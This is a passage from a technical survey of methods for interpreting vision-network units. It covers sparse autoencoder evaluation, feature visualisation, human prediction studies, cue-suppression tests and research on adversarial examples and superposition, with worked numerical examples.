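The interpretability result is weaker evidence about labels than it seems. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the two versions with restricted decoders were free to learn their encoders. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The score can also miss labels that are too broad. A language model has to tell 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 random ones that don't, and such a sample contains few of the cases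 that would reveal the problem.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of the four SAE designs rebuilt 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design recovered 43% of the features. Accurate rebuilding is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features a network uses.

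The features an SAE learns also depend on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in those weights. Two SAEs shared 42% of their features on a small language model and 30% on a larger one. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret. A feature that has a clear meaning but appears in only one run may usefully describe the layer, but it is hard to argue that it is one of the layer's basic parts.

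### Autoencoders on vision models

Evidence from vision models is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by looking at the images that activated their features. Some trained features were clearer in two of the four layers, but many in the other two were ambiguous. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that SAE features from a vision transformer helped classify unfamiliar kinds of images. This is evidence that the features carry information, but it doesn't show that each has a single meaning.

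One common score for whether a feature has a single meaning is the average similarity between the images that activate it, measured with a separate image model. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the score depends heavily on the model used. The average similarity of two images is 0.52 when measured with CLIP but 0.07 with a convolutional version of DINOv3. The same features accordingly scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. A CLIP score of 0.5 may be no better than the score for a random set of images, so the score for random sets should appear beside it.

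Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no judge. It describes each image by the set of SAE features active on it, then averages the overlap (IoU) of these sets across pairs of images that activate the feature being scored. For SAEs trained on the convolutional DINOv3, its correlation with the older score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. However, it evaluates each feature using other features from the same SAE. Scoring a partly random SAE would show how high the score can get without learned directions.

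*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on SAEs for vision transformers and found that most barely agreed. One score uses a language model to infer what a feature detects from captions of image patches, then predict the feature's responses to other patches. Shuffling the captions reduced the correlation between predicted and real responses from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score does depend on what the patches show. But the shuffle tests only the scoring method, not the SAE, and the score still relies on a mixture of top and random images, which Oikarinen and colleagues found to favour broad labels.

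Results on convolutional layers are fewer and older. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of a convolutional network whose units include curve detectors. The SAEs found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and they split some polysemantic units into clearer parts. Filling a gap in an existing series is better evidence than a label found by searching a long list, because we have some idea in advance of what is missing. SAEs may not be the best tool, though. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), directions found by an SAE were more interpretable than single units, but directions from K-means, a simple clustering method, were more interpretable still.

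The near-tie between trained and partly random SAEs shows why a baseline needs the same freedom to fit as the method under test, and this applies to convolutional networks too. For a single filter, that means searching the same list of labels on an untrained or rotated layer. For an SAE feature in a convolutional layer, it means training one SAE on an untrained copy of the network and a partly random one on the trained network, then scoring both alongside the original SAE on the same new images. The near-tie is not evidence that convolutional filters are meaningless, because a filter is learned as part of the network, whereas an SAE is a second model that a researcher fits afterwards. The size of the gaps doesn't carry over either, because it comes from language models with far larger sets of features.

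## Looking at the images that excite a filter

The scores in the previous section can only test a label that has already been proposed. To find a label, or to judge a doubtful one, researchers usually look at images that excite the unit. They either search a collection of real images for those that produce the strongest responses or compute an artificial image, called a feature visualisation.

An easy way to find the images that most excite a filter is to run every image through the network, reduce the filter's feature map for each image to a single number, and sort the images by that number. The number is usually the map's average or its maximum, and the choice affects which images rank highest. Suppose a 13 × 13 feature map has the value 10 at four positions and 0 elsewhere for an image of a lamp, and 1 at all 169 positions for an image of a lawn. The lamp ranks higher by maximum (10 against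 1), but the lawn ranks higher by average (1 against 0.24).

Real images that excite a filter also contain whatever usually accompanies the feature it responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that computing an image that excites the filter separates what causes the response from what merely occurs alongside it.

### Computing an image

A feature visualisation is the solution to an optimisation problem:

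x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)],

where x is the image, a(x) the unit's response (typically the average of its feature map), R(x) a penalty on unwanted images and λ the strength of the penalty. The search starts from random noise and repeats the step

x ← x + η · ∂/∂x [a(x) − λR(x)].

This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

Without a penalty or some other constraint, the result is mostly a fine, high-frequency pattern that looks like noise. Part of the explanation is that many layers move their filters more than one pixel at a time. Take a filter with the weights 1 1 1, which responds to brightness, and move it along a row of nine pixels in steps of two. It covers pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and 7–9, so pixels 3, 5 and 7 count twice. The gradient of the summed response is

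1 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 1.

A step of 0.1 from a uniform grey of 0.5 changes the row to 0.6 0.6 0.7 0.6 0.7 0.6 0.7 0.6 0.6. The row now has fine stripes, even though the filter responds most to plain white. In two dimensions the same unevenness produces a checkerboard, and pooling layers have a similar effect.

The objective doesn't favour images that resemble photographs, so the pattern remains. Olah and colleagues don't consider this a full explanation, and they suspect the pattern is closely linked to the imperceptible changes that can alter a network's prediction. The unit does respond strongly to the noisy images, but they are a poor guide to how it responds to photographs.

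### What each constraint adds

A smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For a row of eight pixels, the stripes 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 give a penalty of 7, a single edge (0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1) gives 1, and a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 gives 0.14. The penalty suppresses noise, but it also softens sharp edges and fine stripes, so the image for a filter that detects them will look softer than the pattern the filter responds to. Blurring the image after every step has a similar drawback.

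With random shifts, the program instead moves, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. In the example above, moving the row by one pixel swaps the 1s and 2s in the middle of the gradient, so averaging over both positions gives 1.5 everywhere there and the stripes disappear. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels. The resulting picture may make a unit seem more tolerant of small displacements than it is.

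Frequency weighting describes the image as a sum of waves and slows changes to the finer ones. If each wave's amplitude is a variable divided by its frequency f, one step of plain gradient ascent changes the amplitude by an amount proportional to 1/f². A wave with 100 cycles across the image then grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, given the same gradient. The best possible image stays the same, but the search may end at a different one. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) fixes every wave's amplitude at its value in a typical image and lets the search change only how the waves line up. Every visualisation then has a natural mix of coarse and fine detail, whether or not that mix is needed to excite the unit.

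The most realistic pictures come from image generators trained on photographs. Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the generator. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) avoids generators but still relies on real images. Its method looks for an image that produces the same distribution of responses in earlier layers as a set of reference images. For a unit in a middle layer, the references are the image patches that excite it most. If many patches with a bird's beak also contain grass, this matching would add grass to the picture, so the method weights each response by its estimated relevance to the unit. The pictures are easier to recognise than older ones, but they depend on the top images, so they cannot serve as an independent check on them.

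A useful control is to run the same optimisation, with the same constraints, on random mixtures of units and on an untrained network. Olah and colleagues found that the images from random mixtures often looked interpretable too, though less often than those from single units. A recognisable picture is therefore weak evidence that the unit is special.

A single picture also shows only one way to excite a unit. One visualisation in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues computed several images at once and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element was the texture of fur. Real images that excited the unit supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. The reward for differences can introduce unrelated details,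 such as eyes, so these pictures also need checking against real images.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a compromise between real and optimised images. Instead of keeping only images above a threshold, they reweight all natural images:

q(x) = p(x) · e^(βs(x)) / Z,

where p is the distribution of natural images, s the strength of the feature, β the amount of emphasis and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of images have a strength of 0, 9% a strength of 1 and 1% a strength of 2. With β = 2, the shares become 43%, 31% and 26%. Strong images are now common, but weaker ones remain visible, and a small change in β cannot suddenly exchange one set of images for another, as a small change in a threshold can. To draw such images, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image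 generator, so the doubt about what the generator contributes applies here too. They tested the method on a DINOv3 vision model.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

If these images explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new ones. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that produced its lowest responses. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, also excited the unit, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

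The visualisations were informative, but real images were a better guide to how units respond to real images. In an experiment with ten experts and 45 units, participants were right 92% of the time after seeing real images and 82% after seeing visualisations. They were also 3.7 seconds faster with real images. In a second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 other units, the scores were 91% with real images and 72% with visualisations. When participants saw only one strongly exciting image, the scores fell to 73% and about 65%. Experts did no better than laypeople, and scores were not significantly higher for units that looked interpretable in advance than for randomly chosen ones.

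People can choose between two very different photographs without knowing which part of an image matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore showed people two copies of one photograph, each with a grey or coloured square over a different place. Participants guessed which copy excited the unit more. The 323 participants, recruited online, were right 67% of the time with visualisations, 66% to 67% with real images and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images at all. Always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied part of the picture gave 63%. Visualisations and real images therefore didn't help much in locating the cause of a response, and visualisations had no clear advantage in the task that should have suited them best.

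Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task of choosing between two photographs to 767 units in nine networks. Participants scored around 80% when given real images as examples, and did worse with visualisations in every network. Training a ResNet-50 to resist imperceptible changes to its input images made its visualisations more useful, but real images still worked better.

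They then made the questions harder for two of the networks by taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the extremes. The reference images stayed the same. At the 99th percentile, accuracy with real images had already dropped sharply, and accuracy with visualisations was close to chance. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not necessarily easy to predict at lower percentiles. The high scores in the original task therefore measure only how well people understand a unit's most extreme responses.

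### A baseline for the human test

Even the scores at the extremes are partly inflated. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly exciting reference images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking. These should reveal almost nothing about the feature, yet participants scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer. They could still use the images with low responses to work out the answer by elimination.

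The two networks have different baselines, so their raw scores are not comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In one, participants click where they think a feature is active on a new image. The researchers score the click against a heatmap of the feature, with the map's average value scoring 0.5. For example, if the average is higher than 80% of the pixel values and the clicked value is higher than 95% of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.875. In the other task, participants describe the feature in their own words. The researchers measure how well each description fits the images that excite the feature and how closely different people's descriptions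 agree.

They used these tasks on sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, with 377 participants. The median score for clicks ranged from 71% to 86%. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for clicks and for agreement between descriptions. These figures don't apply to convolutional filters, but the same tasks can be used to test them. The result is also a good reason not to treat confidence as evidence.

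Human tests are expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic score that correlates well with their results. The score can help researchers choose which units to examine, but if the human results are inflated, the score may be too.

### Does the network process visualisations like photographs?

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested visualisations without human participants. It used units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, each of which stands for a known class. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

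For every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the responses to two images. They then rescaled it as

(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff),

where r_vis compares a visualisation with photographs of its class, r_same compares photographs of the same class and r_diff compares photographs of different classes. If these correlations are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the result is 0.1. A result of 1 means that the visualisation is as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar than photographs of pizza or aeroplanes.

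The result was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat can have unusual colours and textures and still be a cat. The low similarity in middle layers, which contain units for parts of objects, is harder to dismiss. Running the test on ordinary drawings would show how much of the gap comes from unusual style. The test also covers only one visualisation method and units in the last layer. Passing it would not prove that a visualisation is reliable.

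Someone with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

### What a maximum can establish

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any method of this kind can be guaranteed to predict a unit's response to a new image. Suppose we know exactly which images give the unit's highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. If we guess the midpoint for another image, we are never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

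The images that excite a unit most and least don't determine how it responds to images in between. Suppose a unit depends on a single pixel, and its response is 0 for black, 1 for white, and never falls as the pixel gets brighter. The response might rise quickly and be near 1 at mid-grey, or it might stay near 0 until the pixel is almost white. The maximum and minimum are the same in both cases, so the guess for mid-grey with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5.

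Even if we know that a unit's response is a weighted sum of pixels, the images that excite it most and least tell us little about the weights. For two pixels p and q, the units 0.9p + 0.1q and 0.1p + 0.9q both respond least when both pixels are black and most when both are white. Yet when p is white and q is black, their responses are 0.9 and 0.1. A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum before the nonlinearity, so when the only limit is the range of pixel values, the image that excites it most reveals the signs of its weights but not their relative sizes.

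Predictions can be guaranteed when more is known about how the response depends on the image. For example, if the response is known to change only slowly as the image changes, it is possible to predict at least whether it will be high or low. A weighted sum of a single input is fully predictable. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that visualisations of trained networks are usually wrong, and people did predict extreme responses with their help. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

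### Why the strongest responses are a biased sample

Top images and visualisations both concentrate on a unit's strongest responses, which may not show how much each cause contributes. Suppose a unit adds 2 to its response for a lamp and 1 for dim light. The strongest responses, at 3, all come from lamps in dim rooms, so these images cannot show which of the two matters more. Lamps in daylight produce a response of 2 and dim rooms without lamps produce 1, so including these weaker responses makes it possible to separate the two causes.

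The weaker responses also account for most of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured the size of the effect on accuracy and loss for every image in the ImageNet validation set. The table gives the average share of a unit's total effect that came from the images with the strongest responses:

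| Images included, strongest first | Share of the unit's effect |
|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

The top 15 images matter almost nine times as much as average ones, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the effect. A label based on them may be correct but leave out nearly everything the unit contributes.

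It may also miss a different concept. One unit in the last group of layers responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Another responded to birds at every strength, but the kind of bird varied with the strength. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) similarly reports that networks use several ranges of a unit's responses and that the best description of a unit changes with the range.

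The practical rule is therefore to inspect images across the whole range of responses. For one unit, an investigator can:

1. Sort a large set of images by the unit's response and divide them into bands, such as the top 0.1%, the next 0.9%, the next 9%, the next 40% and the rest.
2. Draw images at random from each band, without choosing the clearest ones, and mark where the feature map is high.
3. Write down a description for each band before looking at the next.
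4. Use the descriptions to predict which of two new images has the higher response, with pairs from neighbouring bands as well as from the extremes.
5. Repeat the predictions with uninformative reference images to find the baseline.

If ten random images from a band all fit a description, up to about 26% of the band could still be exceptions, at 95% confidence. With thirty images, the limit falls to about 10%. If a description holds only in the top band, the label should include that restriction, for example "skiing, at the strongest responses only".

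## Testing which image signal drives a filter

A unit can respond to dogs at every level of activation without being a dog detector. A photograph of a dog contains an outline, fur texture, a limited range of colours and fine patterns too faint for people to see. A unit that responds to any one of these will respond to most dogs. If it responds to fur texture, it will also respond to a sheepskin rug and may miss a dog drawn in outline. These signals occur together in nearly every photograph of a dog, so to find which one drives the unit, the investigator has to change one and leave the others in place.

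### Removing one visible cue at a time

Suppression tests weaken one cue in a set of images and measure what the network loses. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use two transformations for each of three cues:

- For shape, they cut the image into a grid of square patches and either shuffle the patches or rotate each one in place.
- For texture, they apply a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of a similar colour and so smooths fur but keeps outlines, or a Gaussian blur, which also softens edges and removes fine detail of every kind.
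- For colour, they convert the image to greyscale or swap its red, green and blue channels.

No transformation removes exactly one cue. Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained in 800 ImageNet images. Their texture score combines two measures of fine variation, and their shape score combines two measures of how well edges survive. An unaltered image scores 1 on both:

| | Texture left | Shape left |
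|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Shuffled patches, 6×6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotated patches, 6×6 grid | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Image filters that remove texture, such as bilateral filtering, are much weaker than transformations that disrupt shape, such as shuffling. If a unit's response is roughly a weighted sum of the texture and shape left in the image, a pure texture unit keeps 52% of its response after bilateral filtering, and a pure shape unit keeps 80%. A unit that still responds after filtering may therefore be a texture unit. Shuffling separates the two better, because the texture unit keeps all of its response and the shape unit keeps 18%. A unit that is three-quarters texture should keep about 59% after filtering and 80% after shuffling.

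### Testing a single unit

Burgert and colleagues tested whole networks by their accuracy. For a single unit, the same transformations work with the unit's response in place of accuracy:

1. Collect new images with and without the labelled object, and record the unit's average response to each group.
2. Apply one transformation to both groups and record the averages again.
3. Compute the share of the unit's selectivity that remains, R = (d′ − o′) / (d − o), where d is the average for dogs, o the average for other images, and the dashes mark the values after the transformation.
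4. Repeat with several strengths of each transformation, and with other units in the same layer for comparison.

Suppose the averages are 4 for dogs and 1 for other images, and shuffling changes them to 3.9 and 1.5. R is then (3.9 − 1.5)/(4 − 1) = 0.8. The average for dogs hardly changed, but part of it now comes from the straight borders between patches, which also raised the response to other images. If bilateral filtering gives 2.6 and 0.8, R is (2.6 − 0.8)/(4 − 1) = 0.6. The two results are consistent with a unit that responds mostly to fur.

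Shuffling patches of an image reveals little about a unit whose receptive field is much smaller than a patch. A 6×6 grid divides an image 224 pixels wide into patches about 37 pixels wide. A receptive field of 5×5 pixels lies entirely inside one patch at about 80% of positions, since (33/37)² is about 0.80, so the unit will keep most of its response whatever it detects. The test is informative only when the receptive field is larger than the patches, which may require a finer grid.

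A response may also fall because the altered images look unlike anything in the training set. The opposite test, keeping one cue and weakening the rest, can help check for this. Burgert and colleagues ran a version of this test on whole networks by suppressing two cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to zero with only colour.

### Texture or shape?

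In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, whereas people rely more on shape. Their test images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. People tended to classify these images by shape, and networks by texture. The test became a standard way to measure how much networks rely on shape and texture.

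Burgert and colleagues object to several details of that test. The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline. It filled the background as well as the object, so the networks received more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

They also argue that putting two cues in conflict measures which one a classifier prefers, and that a classifier can prefer a cue without relying on it. Suppose a classifier gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, and picks the class with the most points. Given a cat with the texture of an elephant, it will always answer "elephant". But if the texture is removed from an ordinary picture of a cat, it will still answer "cat", because the shape gives "cat" 2 points and every other class none.

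To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues chose 50 images for each of 16 categories and compared networks with 20 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. A 3×3 shuffle suppressed global shape, such as the outline of the whole animal, and a 6×6 shuffle suppressed local shape, such as the form of an ear. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images:

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
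|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

Every network in the table lost the most performance when local shape was disrupted. The two ResNet-50s kept 28% and 62%, and because they share the same architecture, this difference comes from training. A vision transformer kept 64%, about the same as the better-trained ResNet-50.

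The experiment is good evidence against the idea that these networks depend on texture alone, but the gap between 80% and 28% exaggerates the difference between the cues. The bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also breaks up any texture with elements larger than a patch, such as a giraffe's markings in a close-up. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression only reduces a cue and that block borders and smoothing may themselves affect a network. They add that some training methods alter images in ways that resemble the tests, which could account for part of the advantage of modern training. A ResNet-50 had also already classified most of the test images with high confidence.

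The signals a network relies on also depend on its subject matter. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on medical and aerial images as well. The medical networks were more sensitive to colour (except on chest X-rays, which have none), and the aerial networks were more sensitive to texture. A texture filter is therefore unlikely to be a mistake in a network that tells fields from housing estates, because texture is a large part of the difference between them.

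### Useful and robustly useful features

Suppression tests only cover cues that someone has thought of removing. A unit may instead respond to a pattern that people can't see at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give definitions that apply to visible and invisible patterns alike. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A unit's rescaled response is a feature in this sense. For two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* to degree ρ, a number above zero, if

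E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E means the average over images. It is *robustly useful* to degree γ, also above zero, if

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where δ ranges over all permitted changes to the image, such as changes too small to notice. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ but loses or reverses its connection with the label under the worst permitted change.

Suppose two classes differ in brightness and in a faint stripe pattern. Brightness is 0.5 above or below average and matches the class in 80% of images. The stripes have a strength of 0.01 or −0.01 and match the class in 90%. Dividing the brightness difference by 0.5 and the stripe strength by 0.01 gives two features with values of 1 or −1. The brightness feature has a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the stripe feature has 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If someone may change either original quantity by up to 0.02, the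 brightness feature can move by 0.04, so its robust usefulness is 0.56. The stripe feature can move by 2, so its robust usefulness is −1.2. Training for accuracy alone favours the stripes, even though a person looking at the images would notice only the brightness.

Small changes matter because an image has so many pixels. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the largest change in a unit's response is approximately

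ε · Σᵢ |∂a/∂xᵢ|,

where a is the response and the sum runs over all pixel values. A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 of them. If each has a gradient of just 0.001, changing every value by 1/255 of its range can shift the response by 0.59. The direction of each change comes from the sign of its gradient. An investigator can therefore attack a single unit directly, by looking for a tiny change to dog pictures that lowers its response.

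### Training on images that look mislabelled

An image with such changes is called an adversarial example if it makes a network give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial examples to test whether invisible patterns help a network classify ordinary images. They altered each training image slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to a chosen target class, then gave the image that class's label. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

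In one version they chose the targets at random, and in the other each class always had the same target. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and from a version of ImageNet with fewer classes:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
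| Altered, with a fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target version is the stricter test. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and score badly. It can score well only by learning the faint patterns that the alteration added. With random targets, visible features start out unrelated to the new labels, but the alteration may shift them slightly toward the target.

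In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on robust features only. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target images and 6.8%, below chance, after training on the fixed-target images. Visible features therefore explain part of the random-target result, but there is no sign that they explain the fixed-target one.

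The experiment shows that faint patterns in ordinary photographs can predict the class. A filter that responds to one of them has learned something about the data, although the filter's label may be wrong. But the experiment concerns entire networks, so it can't show which units respond to such patterns or how many do.

### Weaknesses of a single network

Some adversarial examples contain no pattern of this kind. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for changes that would fool one network and no others. His method lowers the sum

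L(f, x + δ, target) + averageᵢ L(fᵢ, x + δ, true class),

where L is the loss, f the network to be fooled and f₁ to f₁₀ ten others of the same design with different random starts. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten right. Nakkiran compared the results with those of the usual method on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value:

| | Usual method | Nakkiran's method |
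|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on the examples | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy on shifted labels after training on the examples | 40.4% | 75.9% |

For the last two rows, he repeated the experiment with fixed targets, shifting each class's label to the next class. The network trained on his examples learned the visible content and gave the shifted label about three-quarters of the time. It learned almost nothing that helped it predict the true labels. The changes that fooled the original network were specific to that network and didn't correspond to any pattern in the data.

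In a second demonstration, the images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, so there is no faint pattern to find, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can separate the two classes even when every pixel changes by 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its classification of almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data did not have this weakness.

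Ilyas and colleagues accept these results in their reply. They had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, which strengthens the evidence that the two properties are linked.

That link suggests a test for a single unit. If a tiny change to an image lowers the response of a dog unit in one network, the investigator can show the changed image to a separately trained network and check whether a similar unit also responds less. A drop in both units suggests a shared pattern in the data, while a drop in only the first suggests a quirk of the first network's weights.

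A unit can be sensitive to tiny changes even when its useful signal is visible to people. Nakkiran objects that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is too loose, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all natural images. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, describes a related case, a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Suppose a unit computes 0.6r + 0.8n, where r detects lamps with a usefulness of 0.9 and n is a faint pattern unrelated to lamps. The unit's usefulness is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If a tiny change can move n by 2, the unit's robust usefulness falls to about 0.54 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.06. The definition therefore classes the unit as non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from detecting lamps. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such mixtures, but note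 that a network trained on altered images couldn't have learned from a useless pattern how to classify real ones.

### Do the patterns survive other training methods?

A pattern may help a classifier without being useful for much else. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) by making two altered versions of a training set. One kept mainly the robust features used by a network trained to resist small changes, and the other kept mainly the non-robust features used by an ordinary classifier. They then trained new networks on each version, both in the ordinary way with labels and with three methods that use no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image, masked modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion teaches it to remove noise.

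Li and colleagues judged each network by how well a simple linear classifier could name the images from its internal responses, and divided that accuracy by the accuracy after training on the original images. A score of 1 means that nothing was lost. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The contrast was sharper on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes:

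| | Training with labels | Contrastive learning | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.861 |
| Non-robust features | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. They found that adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

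There is a less damaging explanation for part of the drop. Most of the visible content in the non-robust images is unrelated to the label. Training without labels does little to make a network learn a faint pattern when it could model the visible content instead, whereas training with labels rewards using the pattern. The result therefore shows that the patterns are of narrow use. It doesn't show that they are absent from the data or that classifiers don't use them, so a filter in an ordinary classifier may well depend on one.

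Ilyas and colleagues reported that ordinary training on robust images produces a network that resists small changes. But when Li and colleagues applied a stronger attack, with changes of up to 4/255, such a network classified only 12% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Removing the known fragile patterns from the training images is evidently not enough to make a network robust, which suggests that part of the fragility comes from the network itself.

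### Three features in two dimensions

One possible source inside the network is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has units. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent lamps, beds and dogs. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

lamp = (1, 0), bed = (−0.5, 0.87), dog = (−0.5, −0.87).

If the features are present in strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's response h is the sum of the three directions weighted by these strengths. A later layer can read out feature j by taking the dot product of h with its direction vⱼ. In Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, this readout appears as

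vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The first term is the feature itself and the second is interference from the others. Here, any two directions have a dot product of −0.5. A lamp alone gives readouts of 1 for lamp and −0.5 for bed and dog. A nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero then leaves only the lamp. If a lamp and a bed appear together, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the later layer still finds the right two features, at half strength. If all three appear at full strength, they cancel and the response is zero. The scheme works well when features are rare, because they seldom appear together.

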